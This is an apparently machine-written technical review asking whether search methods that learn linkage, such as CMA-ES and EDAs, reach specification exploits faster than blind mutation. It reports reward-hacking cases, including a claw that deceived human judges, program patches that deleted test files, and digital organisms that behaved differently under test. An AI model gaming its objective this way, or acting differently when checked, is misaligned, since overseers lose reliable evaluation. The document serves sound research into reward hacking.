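# Does search that learns the structure of its search space exploit flawed objectives faster?

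## What is being compared, and what "more dangerous" means

In 1994 Karl Sims published experiments that evolved virtual creatures in a physics simulation. He wanted creatures that walked quickly, so he scored each one by the horizontal speed of its centre of mass. Evolution instead produced tall, rigid bodies that got their speed by falling over (Dharna, Lu et al., *AI Finds A Way*, 2026).

An *optimizer* looks for high-scoring solutions among the *candidates* it could try. The set of all these candidates is its *search space*, which for Sims meant every creature the simulation could represent. An *evaluation* is one scoring of one candidate, and search effort is counted in evaluations. The *proxy objective* is the score the optimizer works on (horizontal speed), while the *true objective* is what the designers want (walking). A *specification exploit* is a candidate that scores well on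 the proxy objective but fails the true one. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, this is usually called a reward hack.

Very different optimizers find exploits. Long after Sims's falling towers, reinforcement learning produced closely related tricks with body shape in a two-dimensional physics world. Dharna and colleagues conclude from repeats like this one that reward hacking is "not specific to a particular optimization algorithm". Such repeats show only that many kinds of optimizer can do it. A search that learns which parts of a solution belong together might still find exploits sooner, or take them further, than one that mutates at random and keeps whatever scores well. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, left open the related question of whether evolutionary methods bring different safety problems from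 the rest of machine learning.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, from economics, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The dungeon game NetHack is a clear example. Agents finish the game so rarely that they can't learn from a reward for finishing it, so researchers commonly train them on the game's score instead. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents at a 2021 competition stayed in the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly.

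*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A text generator can give three answers to a prompt. Two are common, with probability 0.49 each and true quality 0.9 and 0.6. The third is rare, with probability 0.02 and true quality 0.4. The proxy scores the three answers 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, respectively. In ordinary use this proxy looks fine, because the better of the two common answers gets the higher score.

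Suppose a search draws answers at random and keeps the one with the highest score. With only a few draws, it usually returns the best answer. By the 35th draw, the rare answer is slightly more likely than not to have come up, and once it has, the search returns the worst of the three answers.

That search learned nothing and only drew more samples. Consistent with this, *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarizes the research on reward hacking as finding that the gap between proxy and true quality widens with optimization pressure (how far selection has moved the candidates from where they began) and is a property of the proxy. By this account, a search that learns structure would be worse only because it builds up pressure in fewer evaluations. The choice of search may also matter in another way, because an optimizer can exploit only the flaws it can reach,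 and different searches reach different candidates.

### Blind variation and model-based search

In *blind variation*, new candidates come from a fixed random rule that does not learn from earlier scores which changes go together. Suppose a machine has two dials and runs better only if both go up a notch together. A blind rule flips a coin for each dial to decide whether it goes up or down, so each proposal has a one in four chance of raising both, even on the thousandth try.

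*Model-based search* draws its next candidates from a probability distribution, called the *search distribution*, which it fits to the candidates that scored well. In the successful moves, both dials turned the same way. Once the distribution reflects that, the search proposes only matched turns, and half of those go up. With ten dials, the blind rule succeeds once in 1,024 proposals, while matched turns still succeed half the time. The dependence between the dials is called *linkage*. The search needs some good candidates to learn linkage from before it has any advantage.

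Thierens and Bosman (2022), in *Model-Based Evolutionary Algorithms*, list selection as a part of both ordinary and model-based evolutionary algorithms, so selection alone does not make a search model-based. An ordinary algorithm mutates and recombines the selected candidates, whereas a model-based one learns a model from them and uses it to generate new candidates. Cheng, He and colleagues, in *Model-based evolutionary algorithms*, attribute the limits of ordinary algorithms to their operators, which mostly follow fixed heuristic rules and so cannot learn the structure of the problem.

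The population often contains the information anyway. *Parameterless Gene-pool Optimal Mixing Evolutionary Algorithms* (2021) explains that selection makes dependencies stand out, because candidates with the right combinations score better on average. After a few rounds of selection, most surviving machines will have well-matched dials. Blind mutation then turns the dials of one of these machines independently again.

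A blind search can adapt in other ways. The (1+1)-evolution strategy, or (1+1)-ES, keeps one candidate and replaces it when a mutated copy does better. According to *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack* (2019), it centres its random steps on the best candidate and adjusts their size by how often they succeed. It still counts as blind to linkage, because it learns a step size but not which components should change together.

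### Where the structure comes from

People often lump together several kinds of "smart" search whose structure has quite different origins.

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) and estimation-of-distribution algorithms (EDAs) learn correlations between variables during the run. CMA-ES samples candidates from a Gaussian and learns its mean, scale and correlations. An EDA builds an explicit probability model of good candidates and samples new ones from it. In their standard forms, both learn these correlations only from the search's own evaluations.

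In reinforcement learning, the learned structure is held in a policy, the rule by which an agent picks an action in each situation. Rewards update the policy so that actions that tended to lead to reward become more likely. Lehman notes that an evolutionary search scores a candidate on its whole trial, while traditional reinforcement learning uses a reward at every time step. One trial may therefore give the reinforcement learner a good deal more information, so allowing both methods the same number of evaluations may not make the comparison equal.

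A pretrained language model already has knowledge when a search run starts. AlphaEvolve is a system in which language models write the mutations in an evolutionary search over programs. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) relays a user's account of a run that created a new type of list and changed what the list's length meant, and it attributes the ingenuity of such hacks to the language model. Random edits to program text would almost never produce that trick, and the search did not have to discover from its own scores what a list is. So if this kind of search reaches an exploit before random edits do, that is weak evidence of learning during the run. A fairer test would run the same language model twice, once with the earlier scores in its prompt and once without them.

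Many systems combine these methods. Developers pretrain a language model on text and then train it further by reinforcement learning, and somebody may later use it inside an evolutionary loop.

"Model" also has a second meaning. The models above describe good candidates, while a *surrogate* models the objective by predicting the score a candidate would get. According to Jin's *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation*, surrogates are usually built because evaluating the real objective takes too many resources or because no explicit scoring function exists. Optimization with either kind of model is called "model-based optimization". *Diversity By Design* (2025) describes the characteristic failure of surrogates, which is that they can overrate designs unlike those in their training data, and ordinary optimizers exploit the error. CMA-ES can run on a surrogate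 or on the real objective. If it runs on a surrogate and finds an exploit, the flaw may lie in the surrogate, and a blind search could have found the same one.

### Three ways to be more dangerous

"More dangerous" could mean that a search finds its first exploit in fewer evaluations, that it produces a larger gap between proxy and true score at a fixed budget, or that its exploits are harder for people to notice. Each is measurable, and a search can be worse on one but not on another.

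The simplest measure of speed is the number of evaluations a search needs to find an exploit. In the example with three answers, random drawing needs 50 draws on average to hit the rare one. Runs that never find an exploit complicate this measure, because if the average leaves them out, a search that succeeds only on easy cases will look fast.

The gap between the proxy and the true score takes more care. It needs a common scale, which NetHack points and finishing the game do not have, so in a case like that one has to report both. As the gap grows, the true score may stall while the proxy climbs, or it may fall. The formal definition that *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) takes from Skalse and colleagues covers only the fall. Looking only at the typical run may also miss the bad ones. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, tracks the gap at each search step.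 Further search does not reliably close it, and at the 90th percentile it often grows.

Some of the gap between the optimized score and the control scores may exist before any search begins. Renz and colleagues used three optimizers, including a genetic algorithm, to design molecules that a classifier would predict to be active against a drug target. They checked the results with control classifiers, trained either on the same data with another random seed or on the other half of the data. The optimized score rose and the control scores lagged well behind, which looked like exploitation. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, then compared the classifiers on molecules that no optimizer had produced. Among the highest-scoring molecules, the classifier under optimization and the one trained on the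 other half of the data already differed by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. That initial disagreement was enough to account for the gap, although Langevin and colleagues do not rule out that the optimizers also exploited something. Any comparison of two searches needs this baseline so that the scorer's existing errors are not attributed to the search.

How easily people notice an exploit depends on what they look at. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a reinforcement learning agent circled a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, so the problem is obvious from watching the boat but not from the score. Watching can also mislead people. In another experiment, they judged from video whether a robot claw had grasped an object, and the claw ended up between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared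 to be holding the object. Dharna and colleagues describe both cases. The record of known exploits probably leans towards the obvious ones. It is certainly incomplete, since experimenters tend to fix a faulty score and move on, and Lehman points out that these failures often go unreported.

### The nearest controlled comparisons

No published study appears to have run blind mutation against CMA-ES or an EDA on a deliberately exploitable objective.

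The closest comparison is an experiment on fooling image classifiers. In *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies*, Qiu, Custode and Iacca (2021) gave (1+1)-ES and CMA-ES up to 10,000 queries (evaluations) per image to find a small change that makes a classifier name the wrong object. The researchers wanted these failures, so they are not unintended exploits, but the search problem is much the same, since the search has to find an input on which a learned scorer goes wrong. On the classifier ResNet-50, they varied how much the search could change each pixel value.

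| Cap on the change | (1+1)-ES success | CMA-ES success | (1+1)-ES median queries | CMA-ES median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 22.1% | 83.5% | 10,000 | 1,276 |
| 0.03 | 48.6% | 99.6% | 10,000 | 335 |
| 0.05 | 70.7% | 99.9% | 17 | 21 |
| 0.07 | 86.4% | 100% | 4 | 3 |
| 0.09 | 95.3% | 100% | 2 | 1 |

At a cap of 0.05, CMA-ES succeeds on far more images, but the median number of queries is about the same. The medians don't measure learning, because CMA-ES ran with a population of 25, so its first 25 queries are random draws from the starting distribution, and it had succeeded on half the images before its first update. Its large advantage appears where the change has to be faint. This is loosely relevant to whether people would notice the change, since a tighter cap should make it harder to see, but no human judges took part.

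The learned correlations may not explain the result. Each candidate had 3,072 numbers, so a full covariance matrix has about 4.7 million distinct entries, and 10,000 queries are enough to estimate only a small part of it. Qiu and colleagues suspect that simply having a population made the difference, but they did not test this.

Two comparisons from late 2026 bear indirectly on the question. In one, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) gave CMA-ES and pure random search 120 candidates each. Each candidate was a set of twelve numbers defining an extra reward for a reinforcement learning agent, and its score was how well agents trained with that reward learned two tasks, on three random seeds per task. Three seeds give a noisy score, which is a proxy of a sort. On ten fresh seeds per task, the scores of the three CMA-ES finalists fell by 0.10 to 0.18 and those of the three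 random-search finalists rose by 0.02 to 0.11, so all three random-search finalists ended up ahead. The fall would be expected if CMA-ES had selected harder on noise. But noise does not explain the rise, and Metoyer gives the change of seeds as another possible explanation and warns that one run of each method is not enough to rank them.

Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Evolution*, searched for spacecraft controllers under formal checks, which leave the optimizer little to exploit. On one problem, attitude control, they compared CMA-ES with searches in which a language model wrote about one proposal in five and random mutation produced the rest. With equal numbers of proposals, no model detectably beat CMA-ES. When language models wrote every proposal, one of the two models tested beat CMA-ES, and the other did worse than it had when mixed with mutation.

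## Blind variation and the exploits it has found

### Three blind searches

Pure random search, which Metoyer compared with CMA-ES, is the simplest blind search. It draws every candidate independently from the same distribution, so earlier scores don't affect later draws, and it stores only the best candidate so far. Optimization researchers also use "random search" for methods that learn from earlier scores, so *Policy Search in Continuous Action Domains* (2018) calls this one "truly random search".

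Random search is therefore bad at collecting small improvements. If a row of 100 switches is scored by the number that are on, a random row scores about 50, and the best of 10,000 random rows typically scores about 69. For rows of n switches, *Theoretical Study of Optimizing Rugged Landscapes with the cGA* (2022) proves that the best of polynomially many random rows will almost certainly have only slightly more than half its switches on.

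Like the (1+1)-ES, the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm (EA) keeps one candidate, the parent. At each step it copies the parent, flips each switch in the copy with probability 1/n, and replaces the parent with the copy if the copy scores at least as well. Doerr (2018) gives this as the basic version in *Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics*. The algorithm keeps no record of the copies it rejected or of which flips helped. But keeping the parent is enough to turn on all 100 switches in little more than 1,000 evaluations on average.

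Blind variation can also get stuck when scores are noisy, because a parent that scored high by luck is hard to replace. *Theoretical Study of Optimizing Rugged Landscapes with the cGA* includes tests on a version of the switch problem with random noise in the scores. After n² evaluations, the (1+1) EA had never found a row with more than 60 percent of its switches on.

A simple genetic algorithm keeps a population of perhaps a few hundred candidates. It selects high-scoring parents, builds each child from two of them by *crossover* (for example, by taking each switch from one parent or the other at random), and then mutates the child. All rates are fixed in advance. The population stores many partial solutions, but crossover, like mutation, does not take linkage into account. If switches 3 and 58 help only as a pair, crossover is as likely to separate them as any other two.

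### How long a blind search has to wait

Suppose an exploit needs k particular switches to flip, and flipping only some of them lowers the score. The (1+1) EA rejects every partial version, so all k have to flip in the same copy. Each flips with probability 1/n. If the other n − k switches also have to stay as they are, the chance that a given copy is the exploit is

p = (1/n)^k × (1 − 1/n)^(n−k)

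and the average wait is 1/p evaluations. The second factor is never below 1/e, or about 0.37, so the wait lies between n^k and about 2.7 times n^k.

If each of the k flips raises the score on its own, the algorithm can keep each one while it searches for the rest. When i flips are still missing, the probability that a copy makes exactly one of them and changes nothing else is at least i/(en). The expected total wait is at most en × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k). For 100 switches, the two cases compare as follows.

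| Flips needed | Average evaluations if all must come at once | Average evaluations if each one helps (at most) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 | 270 |
| 2 | 26,800 | 410 |
| 3 | 2.65 million | 500 |
| 4 | 262 million | 560 |

If the helpful flips have to come in a fixed order, the last column becomes 270 times k, which is still small.

Theorists study the hard case with *jump functions*. The score counts the switches that are on, as before, but it drops sharply just before the row is complete, so the last k switches have to come on together. *Better Runtime Guarantees Via Stochastic Domination* (2018) breaks a run on a jump function into many short waits and one long one. With 100 switches and k = 3, the average run takes fewer than 1,000 evaluations to reach 97 switches and another 2.65 million to make the last jump.

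That last number depends partly on the mutation rate. In *Fast Genetic Algorithms*, Doerr, Le and colleagues (2017) show that a rate of k/n is close to the best for a gap of k. For three switches out of 100, it cuts the wait to about 710,000. Usually nobody knows k beforehand, so they propose drawing a new rate for each copy from a distribution that sometimes gives large values. On gaps of eight, this was at least 2,000 times faster than the usual rate of 1/n at every row length they tried, from 20 to 150. This method is still blind variation, so a study that compares a structure-learning search only with mutation at rate 1/n could easily credit learning with a gain that a better mutation rate would have supplied.

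Crossover can help too. Suppose two rows are stuck in front of a gap of three, and the three switches missing from one are all on in the other. The rows differ in six places, so crossover has a 1 in 64 chance of picking the "on" setting at all six. In practice, populations tend to fill up with near-copies, and the proven gains are smaller. *The Runtime of the Compact Genetic Algorithm on Jump Functions* (2019) cites a result by Dang and colleagues in which the wait grows as n^(k−1) log n rather than n^k. Crossover can't assemble an exploit if every candidate lacks the same three switches, which is likely when turning on only one or two of them lowers the score.

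All of this assumes that very few candidates count as the exploit. If particular settings of three switches trigger it regardless of the other 97, random search will hit it once in eight draws on average. The "needle" problem is the other extreme, where one candidate scores 1 and all the rest score 0. Doerr notes that every reasonable randomized search takes time exponential in n, the number of switches, to find the needle. Learning doesn't help there, because every candidate scores 0 until the search finds the needle.

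### Cases from digital evolution

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who had evolved programs, robots and simulated creatures. The accounts below don't include the number of evaluations the exploits took. Any count given comes from published runs of the same system and indicates only the rough scale.

Karl Sims used a genetic algorithm with mutation and two kinds of crossover. His runs typically had 300 creatures and lasted 50 to 100 generations, so each used at most about 30,000 evaluations. The tall bodies that got their speed by falling over were probably easy to evolve in small steps, since a slightly taller body travels slightly further as it falls. Some of them also somersaulted, which carried them further.

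Sims's swimmers exploited a different flaw, in how the simulator calculated motion. It used short time steps, and its errors built up when parts moved fast. Creatures that twitched small body parts quickly gained energy from nowhere and swam at high speed. Here too, a bit more twitching plausibly gave a bit more speed. His jumpers exploited a bug in the collision code that threw a creature into the air if the corners of two of its body parts touched in a certain way. A gradual path to that exploit is harder to see, although a single lucky contact would have been enough for a high score.

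In Nick Cheney's work on soft robots, the simulator's time step depended on the number of cells in a creature, with fewer cells giving a longer step. Evolution produced creatures with only a few cells, which made the step so long that their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells out, and the repeated pushes made the creatures vibrate quickly across the floor. The step lengthens gradually as a creature loses cells, but the pushes begin only once the step is long enough for cells to sink in. It is unknown whether creatures scored better as they shrank towards that point.

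This line of work used CPPN-NEAT, which evolves a small network that decides, from a cell's coordinates, whether the cell exists and what it is made of. One mutation of the network can remove or change a whole block of cells. In *Unshackling Evolution*, Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013) ran CPPN-NEAT with 30 creatures for 1,000 generations, or 30,000 evaluations per run. They also ran a genetic algorithm that stored every cell separately, with 5,000 values per creature, and it barely improved over the same number of generations. So a blind search can make coordinated changes if people give it an encoding in which one mutation affects many parts. CPPN-NEAT is a borderline case of blind search, because selection also reshapes the networks and so changes what later mutations do.

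In a case from 1997, Robert Feldt evolved control software for the brakes that stop aircraft as they land on a carrier. The score penalized large forces on the plane and the pilot. Some candidates applied a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero, which gave them a perfect score. More force should make the score worse right up to the overflow, so a series of small improvements would not lead there. Yet near-perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, most likely because many settings caused an overflow and random variation soon produced one.

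Lehman and colleagues describe a harmless example of the same effect. Two researchers evolved robots to drive towards a light and expected a well-known steering design, but many of the robots spun their way there. Spinning took up a huge part of the search space and the expected design only a tiny part.

### Program repair, where someone counted

GenProg is a genetic algorithm that repairs software. Its candidates are lists of edits to a faulty program, and its score is the number of tests the edited program passes. When researchers gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed, it produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list is never out of order. In another experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched a file of correct answers. One candidate deleted the file, and the scoring code then gave perfect scores to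 that candidate and to the others in its population.

*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) gives figures on how often this happens with GenProg, whose developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects. For 37 of the 55, no patch gave correct output even on the test inputs. Some of the tests had checked only that the program finished without reporting an error. For the other 18, at least one patch gave correct output on the test inputs, and GenProg had correctly fixed 2 of those 18 defects.

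Of the 110 patches that passed, 104 were each equivalent to a single change that removed some of the program's functions. In terms of the table above, these are exploits with k = 1. The score gave almost no guidance, because most of the faulty programs already passed every test but one, and a patch either passed that last test or failed it. Qi and colleagues point out that genetic search can easily turn into random search under these conditions. RSRepair, which searches at random, needed fewer trials than GenProg on 23 of 24 defects in a comparison by its developers. Qi and colleagues then built a system called Kali that can only remove functions. It found passing patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, while GenProg found passing patches for 18.

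An optimizer doesn't have to learn the structure of its search space to find exploits. Blind search found them in physics simulators, a force calculation and test suites, often by routes that seem short or unobstructed. Learning linkage would probably save little time on such routes.

### Why the anecdotes give no rate

Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on digital evolution mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 in what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Some of these aren't exploits, such as the robot that solved its task by walking on its elbows. Nobody recorded how many runs produced nothing unusual. The later collection by Dharna and colleagues has 26 anecdotes, largely from deep learning and reinforcement learning. The two totals depend more on whom the editors asked than on the algorithms.

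The records are also biased toward exploits that are easy to find. Blind search would hardly ever reach exploits that need many simultaneous changes, so few would be recorded even if they were common in the search spaces. The recorded exploits are therefore poor evidence that most exploits are easy to find. A search that learns linkage might find different exploits.

### Fixing the score and running it again

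Lehman argued in 2019 that reward hacking in evolutionary computation is usually a nuisance. The experimenter sees a strange result, understands it in hindsight, patches the score or the simulator and starts again. Sims, for example, let each creature fall and settle before he started measuring its speed. If the evolution is simulated, the experimenter may lose little more than time and effort.

This depends on the patch working, and the first patch often doesn't work. Peter Krcah wanted to evolve creatures that jumped, so he scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into motionless towers. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, and got creatures with a heavy head on a long pole, which toppled over and swung their feet into the air. Their scores were nearly ten times better, and he saw that they weren't jumping only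 when he watched them. In another project, William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists ruled that out, it found an arrangement that broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

It also depends on somebody noticing the exploit. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms and wanted to stop them from evolving faster replication. His system tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the surviving organisms didn't replicate when they received them. When Ofria varied the inputs, the next organisms only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up replication, so some passed the test and replicated quickly afterwards.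 He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along whole lineages. Blind mutation had produced behaviour that was very hard to notice because it appeared in normal running and disappeared under test.

Lehman limits the argument to simulation. When researchers evolve controllers on physical robots, or evolve them in simulation and then move them to real machines, a bad candidate can damage the robot or its surroundings before anyone fixes the problem. Software poses a similar risk once people start using the results. Qi and colleagues found that some of the patches that passed every test had introduced new security vulnerabilities. When they gave GenProg stronger tests and reran it on the defects it had patched incorrectly, it produced no patches.

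## How CMA-ES and estimation-of-distribution algorithms learn correlations

CMA-ES and estimation-of-distribution algorithms (EDAs) both fit their search distributions to good candidates. CMA-ES usually works on continuous numbers, such as the weights of a small neural network, while EDAs mostly work on discrete choices, such as rows of switches. *Integer Natural Evolution Strategies* (2026) still describes CMA-ES as the state of the art among evolution strategies.

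### One generation of CMA-ES

CMA-ES draws its candidates from a Gaussian, so they form a cloud of points. The mean m is the centre of the cloud, the step size σ sets its overall scale, and the covariance matrix C sets its shape. For n parameters, C is an n × n table. Its diagonal entries give the variance of each parameter, and the other entries measure how strongly each pair of parameters varies together. C usually starts as the identity matrix I (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), which makes the cloud round.

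Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, sets out the steps of a generation. The algorithm first draws λ candidates:

x_k = m + σ y_k, with y_k drawn from N(0, C), for k = 1, …, λ

N(0, C) is a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance C, so y_k is a random step and x_k is the resulting candidate. The default λ is 4 + ⌊3 ln n⌋, which gives 6 candidates for two parameters and 24 for a thousand.

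The algorithm then sorts the candidates by score. From here on, y_1 means the step that led to the best candidate, y_2 the step to the next best, and so on. The better half, μ candidates in all, get positive weights w_1 ≥ … ≥ w_μ that add up to 1. The mean moves by the weighted average of their steps:

⟨y⟩ = w_1 y_1 + … + w_μ y_μ

m ← m + σ ⟨y⟩

Next comes the covariance matrix:

C ← (1 − c_1 − c_μ) C + c_1 p_c p_cᵀ + c_μ (w_1 y_1 y_1ᵀ + … + w_μ y_μ y_μᵀ)

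Here yyᵀ is the matrix of products of every pair of entries in the step y. If two parameters both increased or both decreased, the product of their changes is positive and pushes up their shared entry in C. The learning rates c_1 and c_μ set how much of the old matrix each generation replaces. The c_μ term, called the rank-μ update, uses the best steps of the current generation.

The part with c_1, the rank-one update, uses the *evolution path* p_c, which is a fading sum of the mean's recent moves:

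p_c ← (1 − c_c) p_c + √(c_c (2 − c_c) μ_eff) ⟨y⟩

The rate c_c controls how fast old moves fade. The number μ_eff = 1/(w_1² + … + w_μ²) is the effective number of selected candidates, and the square root keeps the path on the same scale as a single step. The path is useful because moves back and forth cancel out in it, while the rank-μ update treats them the same as steady progress, since yyᵀ is the same for a step and its exact reverse.

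The step size has its own path, p_σ:

p_σ ← (1 − c_σ) p_σ + √(c_σ (2 − c_σ) μ_eff) C^(−1/2) ⟨y⟩

σ ← σ × exp[(c_σ / d_σ) × (‖p_σ‖ / E‖N(0, I)‖ − 1)]

The factor C^(−1/2) undoes the stretch of the cloud that produced the samples, so moves in all directions are comparable. ‖p_σ‖ is the length of the path, and E‖N(0, I)‖, roughly √n, is the length it would have on average if selection were random. The rate c_σ works like c_c, and d_σ is a damping constant near 1. When the mean keeps moving the same way, the path grows long and σ increases, but when successive moves cancel, σ shrinks.

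This leaves out two refinements in Hansen's version. The update of C gives negative weights to candidates in the worse half, which reduces variance in the directions of bad steps. A switch also pauses the update of p_c when σ is far too small.

### A narrow ridge

Take the machine with two dials again, now with continuous settings a and b and the score

400 − (a + b − 20)² − 100 (a − b)²

The score is highest, at 400, when dials a and b are both set to 10. The search starts with both at 0, where the score is 0. The score rises gently along the diagonal, where the dials match, and falls off steeply on both sides. Turning up a alone raises the score only if the turn is smaller than 0.4, and by 4 points at most. Turning both dials up by 1 raises it by 76 points.

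Suppose CMA-ES starts with a round cloud and σ = 1, and happens to draw these six steps:

| Step (a, b) | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.8) | 65 | 0.64 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | 27 | 0.28 |
| (−0.2, −0.3) | −21 | 0.08 |
| (−0.9, −0.7) | −71 | 0 |
| (−0.5, 1.2) | −261 | 0 |
| (1.1, −0.6) | −269 | 0 |

The mean moves to about (0.71, 0.60), where the score is about 49. All three selected steps lie near the diagonal. With the default learning rates, c_1 = 0.155 and c_μ = 0.058, the shared entry for a and b in C rises from 0 to 0.15, which gives a correlation of 0.16. The cloud is now about 17 percent longer than wide, and its long axis points roughly along the ridge. The third step went the wrong way and pulled the mean back a little, but it still helped to stretch C. The step size falls by about 4 percent because a path with only one move is short.

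Each generation replaces about a fifth of C, so the cloud can adapt to a ridge like this one fairly quickly. The ideal cloud is ten times as long as it is wide, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.98. With that shape, searching the ridge is equivalent to searching a round hill with a round cloud. Hansen says there is strong evidence, though no rigorous proof, that this is the best choice of C on hills of this kind.

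A step that goes one standard deviation up the ridge and one across it can gain far more when the cloud is stretched. In a round cloud, this step turns only one dial, and at its best size, about 0.2, it gains 4 points. In the fully stretched cloud, the best such step turns a by 5.5 and b by 4.5, and it gains 200 points. A blind search that adapts its step size, such as the (1+1)-ES, can't get this advantage because it has to shrink its steps until the sideways part does little harm, which shrinks the useful part as well.

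The sampling distribution in CMA-ES is always shaped like a single ellipsoid. If the ridge bends, CMA-ES has to learn the new direction as it follows the bend. It can represent two separate groups of good candidates only with an ellipsoid wide enough to cover both and the space between them.

### Slopes that keep rising

Some exploits can raise the score indefinitely, as when a simulated creature scores higher the taller it is. In these cases, the reference point used to update C makes a large difference. CMA-ES measures the selected steps from the old mean, while EMNA, a simpler Gaussian EDA, measures the spread of the selected candidates around their own new mean.

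Hansen compares CMA-ES and EMNA on a steady slope, keeping the best 50 of 150 candidates. CMA-ES estimates a variance along the slope about 1.47 times the old one, while EMNA's estimate is about 0.28 times the old one. If EMNA adopts its estimate in every generation, its steps shrink so fast that it stops within about 2.3 of its original standard deviations, even if the score keeps rising beyond that point. CMA-ES takes longer steps as the slope continues. If a flawed objective kept rising like this, CMA-ES could exploit it much further than EMNA, although both algorithms fit a Gaussian to good candidates and can learn correlations.

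### Only the ranking counts

CMA-ES uses the scores only to rank the candidates. If the first step in the table had scored 65 million instead of 65, every other number in that generation would have been the same. Feldt's aircraft brakes got a perfect score from a numerical overflow, and CMA-ES would give such a candidate the same weight as any other top-ranked candidate.

Other evolution strategies do use the size of the score. The version in *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) weights each random step by its normalized reward. Suppose normalizing means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, and one candidate in 30 has an enormous reward while the other 29 have equal rewards. That candidate gets a weight of about 5.4 and each of the others about −0.19, so it determines the direction of the update almost by itself. In CMA-ES, the highest default weight with 30 candidates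 is 0.21.

Ranking limits the influence of a single extreme score, but an exploit that ranks first in every generation still draws the search toward it. Its distance from the mean also matters, because a selected step three times as long moves the mean three times as far and adds nine times as much to C through the rank-μ update.

CMA-ES may also lose an exploit it has found. It moves its mean only part of the way towards the best candidate, and the next generation may contain nothing like that candidate. Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues point out in *Natural Evolution Strategies* (2011) that averaging over the population usually wastes a lucky jump to a better region, whereas a hill-climber that keeps its best candidate can move there at once. The blind (1+1)-ES may therefore be better at keeping an exploit that is an isolated point. People who run CMA-ES usually save the best candidate seen,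 so they could still end up with the exploit even if the search has moved elsewhere.

### The price of a covariance matrix

The covariance matrix C is symmetric, so only n(n + 1)/2 of its n² entries are free to vary. That is 3 entries for two parameters and 500,500 for 1,000 parameters. A single generation can't supply enough information to estimate so many. Hansen puts the effective number of selected candidates needed for a reliable estimate at about 10n, which is 10,000 for 1,000 parameters, while the default population for that many parameters is 24.

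CMA-ES therefore builds up its covariance matrix C over many generations, with learning rates proportional to 1/n² for n parameters. Larger rates would make the matrix degenerate. At the default settings for 1,000 parameters, replacing 63 percent of the original matrix takes about 80,000 generations, or 2 million evaluations.

However, Hansen reports that CMA-ES can learn a nearly optimal C in a number of evaluations proportional to n if good candidates lie along one long direction and all other directions are equally narrow. The mean keeps moving the same way, so the evolution path grows long and contributes much more to the update of C. An exploit that needs many parameters to change together in one fixed proportion could have this form, and CMA-ES would then learn it in far fewer evaluations than the size of C suggests.

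In Qiu, Custode and Iacca's attacks on image classifiers, a full run of 10,000 queries at the default learning rates would replace only about 0.05 percent of the covariance matrix C, although the evolution path might still have found one consistent direction.

A search can save evaluations by learning only the diagonal of C, which has n numbers. It can still learn that one parameter needs larger steps than another, but it can't learn any linkage. Wierstra and colleagues recommend this for large problems, because a search learning the full matrix may use up its budget before it adapts at all. They cite work by Ros and Hansen in which the diagonal version did surprisingly well even on problems with strong dependencies. *A Computationally Efficient Limited Memory CMA-ES for Large Scale Optimization* (2014) offers another compromise. The full matrix remains practical for small problems, such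 as a compact controller for the video game Doom.

For a language model with a billion parameters, C would have about 5 × 10^17 free entries, which would take up 2 exabytes at four bytes each. Evolution strategies for such models usually drop C. *Beyond the Best Guess* draws every step from the round Gaussian, N(0, I), and *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) reports searching directly over billions of parameters. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) mentions a project that used CMA-ES on a language model, but only to tune the singular values (a small set of scaling factors) of add-on matrices that the developers had already trained.

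Like the (1+1)-ES, a search with a round Gaussian of fixed size does not learn which variables are linked. Results from these large-scale evolution strategies, good or bad, are therefore poor evidence about the effects of learned correlations.

### Independent probabilities

EDAs repeat a similar cycle for switches and differ mainly in how much their models can represent. *Theory of Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* (Krejca and Witt, 2018) calls a model univariate if it treats every switch as independent and multivariate if it can include dependencies.

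The simplest univariate algorithm is UMDA (univariate marginal distribution algorithm). It keeps one probability per switch and sets it to the share of selected candidates in which that switch is on. PBIL (population-based incremental learning) moves only part of the way:

p_i ← (1 − ρ) p_i + ρ × (share of selected candidates with switch i on)

Here p_i is the probability that switch i is on, and ρ is a learning rate between 0 and 1. With ρ = 1, PBIL becomes UMDA. According to *A Survey on Recent Progress in the Theory of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2020), PBIL dates from 1994 and UMDA from 1996.

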